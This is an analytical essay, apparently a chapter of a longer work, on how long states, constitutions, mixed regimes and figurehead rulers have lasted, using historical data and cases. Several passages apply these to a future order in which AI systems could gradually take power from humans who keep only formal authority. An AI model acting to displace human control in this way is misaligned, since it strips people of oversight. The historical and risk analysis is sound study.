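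In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, Bennett (2022) built drift and outside attack into one model. He simulated farming states and nomadic confederations in Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500, on a map divided into regions of about 25,000 square kilometres. Each state has farmers and a smaller class of warriors who live off the farmers' surplus. A state can annex a neighbouring region if it can bring 20% more warriors there than the defender. It stops growing when it meets a strong rival or can no longer supply its troops.

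The population keeps growing after that. Sons of warriors find fewer estates to live on, and the elite starts to fight over what is left. In the model, this leads to civil war once the warriors in any region reach 85% of the number it can support. The state then splits into two, each with its own army. These internal crises recur after about 200 years.

Two of Bennett's assumptions largely determine that figure. He assumes that state rule triples the number of people a region can support, so a region that was full before annexation is one-third full afterwards. Its population then grows by at most 1.35% a year, and more slowly as the region fills up. Under this logistic growth, going from one-third to 85% takes

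ln((0.85/0.15) / (0.33/0.67)) / 0.0135 ≈ 180 years

War deaths delay the crisis further. With a growth rate of 1% instead of 1.35%, the same calculation gives about 240 years. The simulation therefore shows that population pressure could produce ageing over the period that Scheffer and colleagues observed, but it can't show that population pressure was the cause.

A state that could end only in this way would be safe for most of two centuries and then in acute danger. But in the simulation rivals can also conquer a state at any age. Conquest would spread out the lifetimes and weaken the age pattern, and with enough conquest the pattern might not be detectable in a sample of 41 or 168 states.

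### The chance of lasting another century

How much the dispute matters in practice depends on a state's age. If the hazard rate is constant, a state of any age has a 63% chance of surviving another century using Arbesman's mean of 220 years, or 71% using Ciliberti's mean of 298 years.

For states whose risk of ending rises with age, we can assume a hazard rate that rises linearly for 200 years and then stays level. The table shows two such curves, one starting at zero and one at half its final level. Both have a mean lifespan of 200 years, the average given in *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), an article in Wageningen University's magazine Resource. The curves illustrate the shape that Scheffer and colleagues found but are not fitted to their data.

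| Hazard rate per year | Chance that a new state lasts 100 years | Chance that a state aged 50 lasts 100 more | Chance that a state aged 200 lasts 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.45% (Arbesman) | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Constant at 0.34% (Ciliberti) | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Rising from 0.31% to 0.62% | 68% | 63% | 54% |
| Rising from 0% to 0.89% | 80% | 64% | 41% |

For a state aged 50, three of the four curves give almost the same result, and the fourth differs mainly because Ciliberti's empires lasted longer on average. The curves diverge for states aged 200. If states age, a new state has a good chance of surviving its first 100 years, but a state that has reached 200 has a lower chance of surviving another 100.

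Sample size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The standard deviation of lifetimes would be about 0.6 times the mean with the steeper of the two rising curves, and about 0.85 times with the gentler one. Ciliberti's figure is 1.04, and a sample of 168 would rarely differ that much from the steeper curve by chance. His database must therefore contain a different mix of states, or date them differently, or both. His paper doesn't mention the one Scheffer and colleagues published two years earlier, and he didn't apply his test to MOROS or Seshat.

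### States that left no record

A database that misses short-lived states will make states seem more likely to end as they get older. Suppose every state faces a constant hazard rate of 0.5% a year, but half of those that end within 50 years are missing from the database. The apparent hazard rate would then be only 0.27% in the first 50 years and the true 0.5% after that, so the risk would seem to nearly double.

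This error could easily occur, because a kingdom that lasted 20 years built fewer monuments and appears in fewer chronicles than one that lasted longer. Many studies also include only large states, and a state that ended early had less time to become large. Bennett criticises an earlier simulation for generating thousands of very small, short-lived states that don't appear in the historical record. The simulation may have been wrong, but some states like these may have existed without anyone recording them.

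However, missing infant states can't explain the whole result. In the example, the apparent rise ends at age 50. For the rise to continue for two centuries, the records would also have to omit many states that lasted 100 or 150 years. This is conceivable for small states in regions with little writing, but much harder to believe for large ones.

Resource reports that the MOROS sample stops at 1800, partly because many later states haven't ended yet and partly because modern states behave differently. Survival analysis can include states that still exist by counting each as having lasted at least until the present. A study that drops them instead loses some of its longest lifetimes, which makes old states look more fragile than they were.

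### One state or several

Dates are a matter of judgement even for well-documented states. Crusaders took and partitioned Constantinople in 1204, and the Ottomans conquered it in 1453. Either year could mark the end of the Byzantine Empire, depending on whether the restored empire counts as a new state. Scheffer and colleagues used a range of estimates for such cases, according to Resilience. In doubtful cases, Taagepera favoured the larger or more durable entity and ignored "times of trouble" between periods of consolidation within essentially the same borders. This rule lengthens lifetimes because it treats some collapses as interruptions in the life of a single state.

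Whether a change of dynasty counts as the end of a state can matter even more. Ciliberti's database treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire, which lasted more than a thousand years, but counts every Chinese dynasty separately. He thinks his results are robust enough that this doesn't matter much. But merging one civilisation's regimes while splitting another's produces both very long and fairly short lifetimes, which helps to give the distribution its exponential shape. In MOROS, the end of a state can be anything from the arrival of a new ruling elite to the loss of government, writing and much of the population.

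The Qing dynasty ruled China from the seventeenth century until 1912, but Taagepera lists China as a continuing polity that began under the Qing and had lasted more than two centuries by 1997. Roman and colleagues treat the Qing and the Republic of China as one state and follow it to Taiwan after 1949, so in their data that state survived the loss of nearly all its territory.

Whether ageing appears can depend on the unit studied, such as rulers or dynasties. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* reports work with two colleagues on the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to AD 1911. Reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, however long the emperor had been on the throne, so emperors seem to have lost power at random. Their dynasties, however, seem to have aged. Chi Xu, a co-author of the MOROS study, told Washington State University that Chinese dynasties of the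 past two millennia had an upper limit of around 300 years.

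## Written constitutions and mixed regimes

Written constitutions are a good place to look for design features that help an order last. They usually have clear dates, whereas historians often disagree about when an empire ended. Drafters also make choices that researchers can compare, such as who takes part, how much detail to include, and how hard the text will be to amend.

A second body of research measures how long governments with both democratic and autocratic features survive. These governments are the closest historical parallel to a mixed order, because two groups hold real power at once and either might try to take the rest.

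### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions, from every independent state except the United Kingdom, between 1789 and 2006. Of these, 192 were still in force. In this dataset, a constitution ends when a government formally suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure.

Half of the constitutions had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. Elkins and colleagues put the half-life at 19 years in the book that followed, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). A constant hazard rate of 3.9% a year comes close to these figures. It gives a half-life of 18 years and implies that 7% of constitutions end before their second birthday, which matches the 2007 study. But it also implies that only 15% reach 50, so old constitutions were somewhat less likely to end each year than a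 constant rate implies.

The 2007 study also gives a mean lifespan of 17 years, which looks too low. If constitutions ended at a constant rate, a half-life of 18 years would imply a mean of 26, and more of them last a long time than a constant rate would predict, which raises the mean further. The half-life is therefore the better guide, but the means still allow rough comparisons. They range from 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe, and they fell from 21 years for the period up to the First World War to 12 years since.

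Elkins and colleagues did not firmly expect the risk of a constitution ending to rise or fall with age. A constitution may fit its society less well as time passes. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. But an old constitution may also have more defenders, because people have learned what it requires and built their institutions around it. In the data, the risk peaked at around age 10 and again at around 35, and began to settle only near 50. Overall, the risk fell with age, whereas Scheffer and colleagues found that it rose for states. Selection may explain part of the decline, since the weakest constitutions end first.

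### Why a ruler would obey a text

Courts can enforce a commercial contract with the help of the police. No outside body can enforce a constitution this way, because the government it is meant to restrain controls the police and the army. Elkins and colleagues argue that a constitution can still restrain a ruler if enough officials and citizens would resist a breach together. Resisting alone is dangerous and achieves little. A written text helps by defining what counts as a breach, which gives each person some reason to expect that others will resist too. Obedience to a constitution is therefore a convention of the kind described earlier, and the barrier is the number of people whose resistance a ruler would have to overcome.

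A ruler who wants to do something the constitution forbids can decide not to do it, have the constitution amended or reinterpreted, or get rid of the constitution. Fewer rulers get rid of a constitution that is easy to amend, because they can more easily change it instead.

Brazil's history illustrates how amendment can help a constitution survive. The constitution of 1934 would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from winning re-election in 1938. In 1937 Vargas declared it void and replaced it with one that gave him more power and a longer time in office. The constitution of 1988 also limited presidential terms, but legislators can amend it if three-fifths of them vote for the change twice. They did so in the 1990s to let the president run again, and the constitution survived. The comparison doesn't prove that ease of amendment made the difference, because the 1934 constitution was only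 three years old and few people were willing to defend it, whatever its amendment rules.

Norway's constitution dates from 1814. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), legislators must propose a change soon after one general election and can vote on it only after the next. Ginsburg and Melton credit the constitution's long life mainly to how easy it is to change, though The Local points out that Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published their paper. In a later count than the 2007 study's, the same article reports that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years. Many of the others had been enacted less than 100 years before the count.

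Amendment keeps a constitution in force partly by removing protections it contained. Brazil's constitution survived in the 1990s because amendments removed limits that had blocked the president. A mixed order with flexible rules could last in the same way, as legislators lawfully transferred one decision after another to AI systems. The legal order would then outlast the human influence it was supposed to secure. A firm limit can also survive. Mexico's 1917 constitution allows presidents a single term, and none had managed to breach that limit by the time of the 2007 study. Elkins and colleagues attribute this to the constitution's enormous legitimacy.

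### How much design matters

The 2007 study estimates hazard ratios, which compare the yearly risk for constitutions that differ in only one measured factor. A ratio of 2 means twice the risk. The intervals below are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Factor | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coup in the same year or the previous two | 2.21 | 1.74–2.81 |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 | 1.10–2.10 |
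| Each new constitution in a neighbouring country within five years | 1.12 | 1.06–1.18 |
| A court with the power of constitutional review | 0.57 | 0.43–0.75 |
| Longest text compared with shortest | 0.26 | 0.09–0.75 |
| Adoption since 1945 rather than before 1919 | 1.72 | 1.26–2.34 |

Ease of amendment had a larger effect than any of these. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. If the risk of ending were constant over time, these figures would imply rates of 0.7% and 4.1% a year, so the less flexible constitution faced almost six times the annual risk.

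Elkins and colleagues were surprised that longer constitutions tended to last longer, because they had expected detailed ones to be harder to adapt and so to fail sooner. Detail may help because it leaves less doubt about what counts as a breach, which makes it easier for people to resist together. The book lists specificity, flexibility and inclusion as features that help constitutions endure.

The evidence for inclusion is weaker, at least in the 2007 study. Constitutions ratified by a referendum or an elected convention tended to last longer in democracies but not in autocracies, and the difference between the two kinds of regime was significant only at the 10% level. Constitutions written under foreign occupation ended at about the same rate as others. The study also filled gaps in its data with yearly averages, and Elkins and colleagues warn that this can make marginal results look firmer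 than they are.

The US constitution, the oldest still in force, fits none of these findings. Ginsburg and Melton remark in The Local that it was adopted by a small group who ignored their mandate, isn't particularly detailed, and is extremely hard to change. It may have been flexible in another way, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly reinterpreted it. Elkins and colleagues expect that when a constitution is difficult to amend, pressure for change will go to the courts instead.

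### When the text and the order part ways

A constitution's lifetime can be a poor measure of how long the political order behind it lasted. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, more than any other country, while its government remained authoritarian throughout. In Chile, by contrast, General Pinochet's 1980 constitution survived the return to democracy, though with major amendments. Colombia also went through several changes of regime under a single constitution.

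Across all countries, only about half of new constitutions came into force within three years of a regime change. About half of transitions to democracy and a third of those to authoritarian rule brought a new constitution within that time. The data therefore show how long formal rules last, and only indirectly how long a group keeps power.

Whether a constitutional change counts as an amendment or a replacement depends partly on what the country calls it. South Korea overhauled its whole constitution several times by formal amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Such cases seem to be exceptions. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.98 between amended constitutions and their earlier versions, but only 0.53 between replacements and their predecessors.

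A more serious objection is that settled countries may choose flexible constitutions, rather than flexible constitutions making countries settled. Elkins and colleagues partly address this by estimating flexibility from the amendment rules instead of the number of amendments, since the same pressures could lead a country both to amend its constitution and to replace it. They also control for wealth, ethnic diversity and the age of the state. But drafters choose the amendment rules, and those who trust their opponents may be more willing to make amendment easy.

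Sorting would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. Suppose flexibility had no effect on survival, and 90% of constitutions lasted 50 years in calm countries but only 10% did in troubled ones. To produce the study's survival rates of 70% for flexible constitutions and 13% for rigid ones, three-quarters of the flexible constitutions but only 4% of the rigid ones would have to belong to calm countries. Sorting that sharp is hard to believe, especially after the controls, but weaker sorting could still account for a good part of the difference.

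### Regimes between democracy and autocracy

*Institutional Inconsistency and Political Instability* (Gates, Hegre and colleagues, 2006) studies political systems between 1800 and 2000. It classifies each by whether people elect the executive, whether other institutions constrain it, and how widely citizens take part in politics. A consistent democracy has all three features, and a consistent autocracy has none. Every other combination is inconsistent.

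They expected consistent systems to last longer because the people in charge gain from keeping them as they are. Leaders in a democracy owe their positions to elections, and an autocrat's circle benefits from keeping everyone else out. In an inconsistent system, those who hold some of the power may be able to use it to get the rest.

Gates and colleagues estimated time ratios, which compare how long two kinds of system typically last, so a ratio of 0.5 means that one lasts half as long as the other. They found that consistent systems were significantly more stable. Dictatorships in which many people took part in politics were the least stable. Among systems with an elected executive, those with strong constraints on the executive but a very small electorate lasted the shortest time.

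*Cliophysics* (2010) reports mean regime durations for 1946–2008, based on the Polity scale, a widely used score for how democratic a country is. "Anocracies" are the regimes in the middle third of the scale.

| Regime | Number | Mean duration (years) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 78 | 10.20 | 8.42–11.99 |
| Anocracies | 53 | 5.04 | 5.02–5.07 |
| Autocracies | 164 | 10.65 | 9.75–11.56 |

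Anocracies, the regimes between democracy and autocracy, lasted about half as long as the others. However, the interval given for anocracies can't be right if it rests on 53 separate durations, because those durations would need a standard deviation of about a month. The true uncertainty must be much larger.

The means for democracies and autocracies are also surprisingly short. *Quantifying the `end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) simulates 100,000 regimes of each kind from estimated yearly chances of moving between Polity scores. Survival falls below 1% after 287 years for full autocracies and after 1,450 years for full democracies. If lifetimes are memoryless, the means are about 62 and 315 years. The figure for democracies is about thirty times the ten-year mean, and much of that gap must come from what counts as an end, because a mean of ten years makes sense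 only if fairly small institutional changes count. The simulated lifetimes also call for caution, because they assume that a regime's future depends only on its present score and they run far beyond the age any modern democracy has reached.

### Does mixing cause the fragility?

Mixed regimes might be short-lived because rulers create them during crises, when any government might be short-lived. In Zaire in 1991, Mobutu Sese Seko faced mutinies and popular unrest, so he legalised other parties and promised free elections. He reversed the reforms a couple of years later, once he had regained the army's support. Friedrich Wilhelm IV of Prussia allowed an elected assembly in March 1848 and dissolved it within eight months.

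Nygård and Knutsen (2015), in *Institutional Characteristics and Regime Survival*, tested this explanation on global data going back to the early 20th century and expected it to hold. But earlier unrest and instability did not account for the short lives of what they call semi-democracies, and neither did other traits of these regimes, such as the lack of a ruling party or of dynastic succession.

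Nygård and Knutsen also tested whether mixed regimes appear shorter-lived because of how the scale works. A regime in the middle can move in two directions, but one at either end can move in only one. If each direction carried the same yearly risk, regimes at the ends would last twice as long as those in the middle, which is about the gap in *Cliophysics*. But in Nygård and Knutsen's data, only 621 of 7,018 yearly observations were of autocracies that could not become more autocratic, and 456 were of democracies that could not become more democratic. They found no evidence that these limits explained the difference in how long regimes lasted.

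In the same study, semi-democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to become more liberal, so the higher risk for semi-democracies must come mostly from changes that made them less liberal, as in Zaire and Prussia. In a mixed order of people and AI, people held all the power first, so the nearest equivalent would be people taking power back from AI systems. The parallel is limited because people might depend on AI systems to run infrastructure, while Friedrich Wilhelm did not need the assembly to run his railways.

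The coding of the middle category remains a problem. The Center for Systemic Peace, which publishes the Polity scores, gives periods without a functioning central authority a score of 0, the midpoint of a scale from −10 to 10, and interpolates scores for periods of transition. Some countries therefore look like mixed regimes when they are only moving from one regime to another. If real anocracies lasted ten years and each transition lasted one, transitions would have to make up 55% of recorded cases to bring the mean down to five. A share that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could still exaggerate the gap.

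Hegre, Gates and colleagues (2001), in *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?*, tested more directly whether recent transitions explain why intermediate regimes have more civil wars. In 152 countries between 1816 and 1992, intermediate regimes were the most prone to civil war even when they had had time to settle after a change. But *The effect of political regime on civil war* points out that parts of the Polity index include a category for factional competition that is often violent, so some of the link between the middle of the scale and civil war is true by definition.

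The fragility of mixed regimes may also depend on the historical period. *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (2026) measures how long countries stay near a given combination of institutions. It finds a stable zone of hybrid regimes early in the period studied. That zone became isolated between 1930 and 1960 and then dissolved. From 1990 to 2020, the most stable regimes were at the democratic and autocratic ends of the spectrum.

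The kind of mixture seems to matter too. *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (2024) uses 25 measures of elections, suffrage and civil freedoms in 172 countries since 1900, and finds that democracies change differently from both autocracies and the regimes in between. It also cites earlier work by the same team in which the capacity to run elections helped to stabilise electoral autocracies, an effect that a single score for how mixed a regime is would miss.

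### Income and the survival of democracy

A democracy's chance of survival varies greatly with its country's wealth. *What Makes Democracies Endure?*, by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and colleagues, covers 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. It counts a country as a democracy if the opposition has some chance of winning an election and taking office. By this definition, there were 101 democracies and 123 dictatorships, and there were 40 transitions to dictatorship and 50 to democracy.

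In *Economic Performance, Institutional Intermediation, and Democratic Survival*, Bernhard, Nordstrom and Reenock cite Przeworski and Fernando Limongi's estimates of how long a democracy could expect to last at different levels of income. The estimate was 8 years in the poorest group of countries and 18 years in the next. Above an annual income of $6,055 per person, democracy was "impregnable". If the hazard rate is constant, the two lifetimes correspond to rates of 12.5% and 5.6% a year.

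No finite record can show that democracies above that income are "impregnable." If a sample contained 700 years of such democracies and no breakdowns, the yearly risk of breakdown could still be as high as 0.43%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a democracy would have a 27% chance of ending within 75 years, though its yearly risk would be only about a thirtieth of that in the poorest group.

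According to *What Makes Democracies Endure?*, higher income did not make dictatorships more likely to become democratic. On this account, wealth raises the barrier to leaving democracy without lowering the barrier to leaving dictatorship. Boix and Stokes call this the "exogenous" theory and dispute it. Under the rival "endogenous" theory, development also makes a transition to democracy more likely.

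The link between income and democracy has also weakened. *Democracy, Development and the International System* reports that income per person alone correctly predicts 91% of yearly observations of regime type before the First World War, 85% between the wars and 76% after 1945. It notes that some researchers trace both wealth and democracy to particular historical circumstances and don't see income as a cause of democracy. If they are right, making a poor country richer would not by itself protect its democracy.

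India is the best-known exception to the pattern. Przeworski (2004) describes it as an enduring democracy that began in 1947 at a very low income. With a constant 12.5% risk of collapse each year, its chance of lasting until 2004 would have been less than one in a thousand. It lasted even though Indira Gandhi suspended elections during her emergency rule of 1975–77.

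## Rulers who kept the title after losing power

Rulers can keep their titles after power moves elsewhere, just as a constitution can stay in force. Frankish kings, Egyptian sultans, caliphs in Baghdad and emperors of Japan all at times had formal authority over soldiers or officials who could have removed them. People in a mixed order might end up in the same position, with the right to command AI systems that no longer need to obey.

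The stronger party usually tolerated such a ruler because he supplied something useful and would have been hard to replace. The difficulty of replacing him varied a great deal between the four cases.

### Merovingian kings and their mayors

The Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks, in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany, from the late fifth century. The mayor of the palace began as the manager of the king's household and became the head of his government. In 687 Pepin of Herstal, mayor of the eastern kingdom of Austrasia, defeated the western kingdom of Neustria at the battle of Tertry. His family then held most of the real power, but Merovingians stayed on the throne for another 64 years.

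The kings supplied legitimacy. Frankish nobles had accepted Merovingian kings for two centuries, but they saw the mayors as rivals of roughly their own rank. Replacing the kings could therefore be dangerous. On the usual account, Grimoald, an earlier mayor from Pepin's family, sent the young heir to Ireland in the 650s and put his own son on the Austrasian throne. The Neustrians captured and executed Grimoald, and his family did not claim the throne again for about 90 years.

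A strong mayor could do without a king for a while. When Theuderic IV died in 737, Pepin's son Charles Martel left the throne empty and ruled alone. After Charles died in 741, his sons faced revolts in several regions, and in 743 they made another Merovingian, Childeric III, king.

Einhard, Charlemagne's biographer, describes the last Merovingians as long-haired kings who recited answers others had written for them. But Einhard served the family that replaced them, so he had reason to exaggerate. Court records show Childebert III, who reigned from 694 to 711, deciding cases against relatives of the mayor of the palace. A few years later, Chilperic II fought Charles Martel and lost.

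The arrangement ended when the mayors found another source of legitimacy. According to Frankish annals, Pepin the Short asked Pope Zachary whether a man without power should be called king, and the pope answered that the title should go to whoever held power. The popes needed an ally against the Lombards, who took Ravenna in 751. That year Pepin had the Frankish nobles elect him king and sent Childeric to a monastery.

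### Slave soldiers of the Ayyubid sultans

Mamluks were soldiers whom a ruler had bought as slaves, usually as boys, and trained for war. Rulers liked them because they had no relatives or estates in the country and depended entirely on their master. Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, bought many more of them than earlier sultans of his Ayyubid dynasty had. His best-known regiment, the Bahriyya, had only about 1,000 men.

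Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusade was advancing on Cairo. The mamluks helped defeat the crusaders at Mansura in February 1250, and in April the Egyptians captured the French king, Louis IX. On 2 May the mamluks killed al-Salih's son and heir, Turanshah, who had been in Egypt for little more than two months.

The sultan supplied pay, equipment and promotion, but the mamluks were loyal to the man who had bought them. Turanshah had arrived with his own followers and was giving them posts held by his father's officers, whom he needed less now that the crusaders were beaten. His attempt to regain control of the army gave its commanders a reason to act before he succeeded.

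The mamluks risked little by killing Turanshah because no other force in Egypt could punish them. Replacing the dynasty was harder, since his relatives still ruled much of Syria. The mamluks first recognised al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, as ruler. After about three months, power passed to her new husband, the commander Aybak, and within days the mamluks made an Ayyubid boy joint sultan with him. They defeated the Syrian Ayyubids in February 1251, and Aybak removed the boy sometime between 1252 and 1254. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

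Al-Salih controlled his mamluks for the rest of his life, so the policy looked like a success for nine years. The mamluks were reliable because they depended on him personally, and his heir could not inherit that dependence.

### Abbasid caliphs and their guards

The caliph claimed to lead the whole Muslim community, and the Abbasid family had held the office since 750. Al-Mu'tasim, caliph from 833 to 842, built up a guard of Turkish slave soldiers. In December 861 some of these guards killed his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil, who had begun to confiscate the estates of one of their commanders. Four more caliphs followed in nine years, and Turkish soldiers deposed or killed at least three of them. Ibn al-Tiqtaqa, a historian writing around 1300, tells of a courtier who said the caliph would reign for as long as the Turks wanted.

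The Turks nevertheless chose an Abbasid every time. Governors across the empire held office by the caliph's appointment, preachers named him in Friday prayers, and his officials raised the taxes that paid the soldiers. When al-Mu'tazz couldn't give the soldiers their back pay in 869, they overthrew him and made his cousin caliph.

The caliphs' family then regained power for several decades. Al-Muwaffaq, the brother of the caliph al-Mu'tamid, took command of the army in the 870s and worked with its Turkish officers. The second loss of power lasted much longer. In 936 the caliph al-Radi handed the army and the finances to a general, and in 945 the Buyids, a military dynasty from northern Iran, took Baghdad.

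The Buyids were Shia Muslims who did not accept the Abbasids' claim to lead the faithful, yet they kept an Abbasid caliph. According to the medieval historian Ibn al-Athir, the Buyid ruler considered replacing him with a descendant of Ali, whom the Buyid soldiers would have revered. An adviser warned the ruler that his soldiers would kill an Abbasid caliph if he ordered it, but might kill the ruler himself if a caliph they believed in ordered it. The Abbasid caliph's lack of authority over the Buyid army therefore protected his office, while his standing with Sunni subjects made him useful to the Buyids.

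The Seljuk Turks replaced the Buyids in Baghdad in 1055. When the Seljuk sultan Mas'ud died in 1152, the caliph al-Muqtafi drove out the sultan's officials, and the Abbasids ruled much of Iraq for another century. The Mongol commander Hülegü took Baghdad in February 1258 and had the caliph al-Musta'sim killed. Advisers had reportedly disagreed over whether this would bring divine punishment. Hülegü drew his authority from his grandfather Genghis Khan, so he did not need a caliph's approval.

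The mamluks who ruled Egypt were former slave soldiers with no royal ancestors, so they gained more from a caliph's blessing than a grandson of Genghis Khan could. In 1261 their sultan Baybars recognised a refugee from the Abbasid family as caliph in Cairo and received from him a formal grant of authority. The line of powerless caliphs in Cairo lasted until 1517.

### Japan's emperors under the shoguns

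Japan's emperors had largely lost control of government before the first lasting shogunate. From the ninth century, regents from the Fujiwara family often governed for them, and in the late eleventh century retired emperors took over much of that role. In 1192 the court gave the title of shogun, or supreme military commander, to Minamoto no Yoritomo, whose armies had won a civil war. Warrior governments then held most of the power until 1868, with some interruptions.

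The emperor appointed the shogun, granted court ranks, and performed rites that depended on his claimed descent from the sun goddess. A warlord who took the throne could not have claimed this descent, and he would have given every other warlord a reason to unite against him. He would also have removed the authority behind the shogun's title, which came from the emperor.

Keeping an emperor was cheap. By the early eighteenth century, the Tokugawa shoguns had assigned the imperial household land that yielded about 30,000 koku of rice a year, enough to feed roughly 30,000 people. The shogun's own land yielded more than a hundred times as much. The court had received less in harder times. Go-Kashiwabara succeeded to the throne in 1500 but had to wait until 1521 for an enthronement ceremony because nobody would pay for it.

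Japanese emperors twice tried to take power back by force. In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba called for war against the shogunate and lost. The victors exiled him and two other former emperors, and replaced the reigning child emperor with another member of the imperial family. Emperor Go-Daigo regained power in 1333, when warriors rebelling in his name destroyed the first shogunate. He governed until 1336, when one of those warriors, Ashikaga Takauji, turned against him and set up a rival emperor. Two imperial courts then competed until 1392. No shogun held effective power between 1573, when the warlord Oda Nobunaga expelled the last Ashikaga shogun from Kyoto, and 1603, when the Tokugawa shogunate began.

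The shoguns could also lose control of their government. After an assassin killed the third Minamoto shogun in 1219, regents from the Hōjō family ruled through figurehead shoguns for more than a century. Formally, the regent was still subordinate to the shogun, and the shogun to the emperor.

The Tokugawa shoguns limited even the emperor's religious powers. In 1627 they cancelled honours that Emperor Go-Mizunoo had granted to senior priests, and he abdicated two years later. But in 1858, under pressure to open the country to American trade, the shogunate asked Emperor Kōmei to approve a treaty, and he refused. The shogunate signed anyway, which let its opponents present themselves as defenders of the throne.

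In January 1868 soldiers from Satsuma and other domains seized the palace gates and declared the emperor's rule restored. The leaders of the revolt against the shogunate then governed in the name of the emperor, who was 15 years old, using the same title that had protected the shoguns for centuries.

### Years in office and years in power

These are the dates for each ruler's loss of effective power and loss of the title.

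| Weaker party | Lost effective power | Lost the title | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merovingian kings | 687 | 751 | 64 |
| Ayyubid sultans of Egypt | 1250 | 1252–1254 | 2–4 |
| Abbasid caliphs in Baghdad | 861, with two recoveries | 1258 | 397 |
| Emperors of Japan | before 1192, with a recovery in 1333–1336 | never | 676 from the first lasting shogunate to the last |

The Abbasids held the caliphate for 508 years, until the fall of Baghdad, but al-Mutawakkil was murdered after the first 111. They clearly lacked control of their own government for 225 of the remaining 397 years, from 861 to 870 and from 936 to 1152. Counting only changes of dynasty would miss both the losses of power and the recoveries.

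Most of these orders were over long before their formal end, if an order ends when its ruler loses effective influence. By the stricter test of losing the means to recover, the Abbasid order had still not ended after two centuries under the Buyids and Seljuks. Keeping the office made recovery possible, because al-Muqtafi in 1152 still had officials, revenues and a claim that people in Iraq recognised.

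The long-lived offices existed among many strong, competing parties. Japanese warlords competed with one another, as did the dynasties of the Islamic world, and each could use a ruler's recognition against its rivals. In Egypt one army held nearly all the force, and the sultan's title soon became dispensable. Frankish politics moved toward the same concentration of force as Charles Martel and his sons defeated their rivals one by one. This suggests that people might keep formal authority longer over several competing AI systems than over one system or a closely allied group. Four cases are too few to confirm this, and Hülegü's example shows that one newcomer who doesn't value the title can end the arrangement at once.

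### Monarchs and landowners as precedents for AI

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that legal title would not secure human influence. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that English kings began with nearly all the formal power and ended as figureheads, as important decisions gradually moved to Parliament and the free press. He said people who own an economy run by AI might likewise become a "useless head of state", unable to understand or direct what they own.

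William IV of Britain dismissed his government in 1834, but the ministers he chose could not win a majority, and within five months he had to take the old ones back. No British monarch has dismissed a government since. The king had kept the legal right to replace a government, but nobody could be sure he had lost the power to do it until he tried.

Duvenaud considers the English aristocracy a better comparison. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land, had the political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. As Duvenaud understands it, they even became slightly poorer in absolute terms.

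*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) develops this argument. It estimates that landed aristocracies declined over 100 to 200 years and gives several causes. Factories and railways replaced farmland as the most profitable kind of capital. Landowners could not buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that needed little outside money. They also couldn't charge an industrialist the full value of a site, because he knew better what a factory there would earn. And owners have less control over a business than the managers who run it.

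The essay also argues that even a small leak of new wealth to outsiders would eventually shrink the original owners' share to almost nothing. How long this takes depends on economic growth. Suppose owners with a share s of all wealth receive slightly less than s of each year's new wealth because a fraction L of their portion goes to newcomers. If total wealth grows at a rate g, then after a year their share is

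s × (1 − Lg/(1 + g))

The table gives the time until their share has halved.

| Leak to newcomers | Wealth grows 3% a year | Wealth grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,400 years | 300 years |
| 50% | 47 years | 6 years |

An order with a 1% leak could therefore last a very long time, even under rapid growth. According to the essay, incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, which would put people in the bottom row. The calculation assumes that both groups save at the same rate and that nobody confiscates anything. If AI owners spent less and reinvested more, the human share would fall faster.

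The essay predicts that human political power will outlast economic power, but British aristocrats lost political power first. The House of Lords, where hereditary peers sat, lost its veto over most legislation in 1911. Peers' average wealth peaked in the first decades of the twentieth century and began to decline only between the world wars, when steam engines had been in use for more than a century. During the Industrial Revolution, titled families had pulled further ahead of the middle class. Duvenaud is therefore probably wrong that industrialisation left aristocrats poorer in absolute terms, though they did lose control of the state.

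### Displaced elites who stayed rich

Losing power did not always mean losing wealth or safety. Responding to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one commenter objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Research on British peers partly supports this. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) reappraises the view that a landed, leisured class was bound to do badly under capitalism. In The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, the researchers put the peers' mean wealth at more than £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century and at about £5 million later.

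A fall of three-quarters is large, but £5 million is still a fortune. The peers' wealth also fell in line with that of rich Britons in general, which suggests that wars, taxes and equalising trends did more damage than anything peculiar to aristocrats. The figures come from probate records, which value what a person leaves at death. Records exist in England and Wales for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018. They leave out much of the wealth held in trusts, so some of the apparent loss may reflect tax avoidance.

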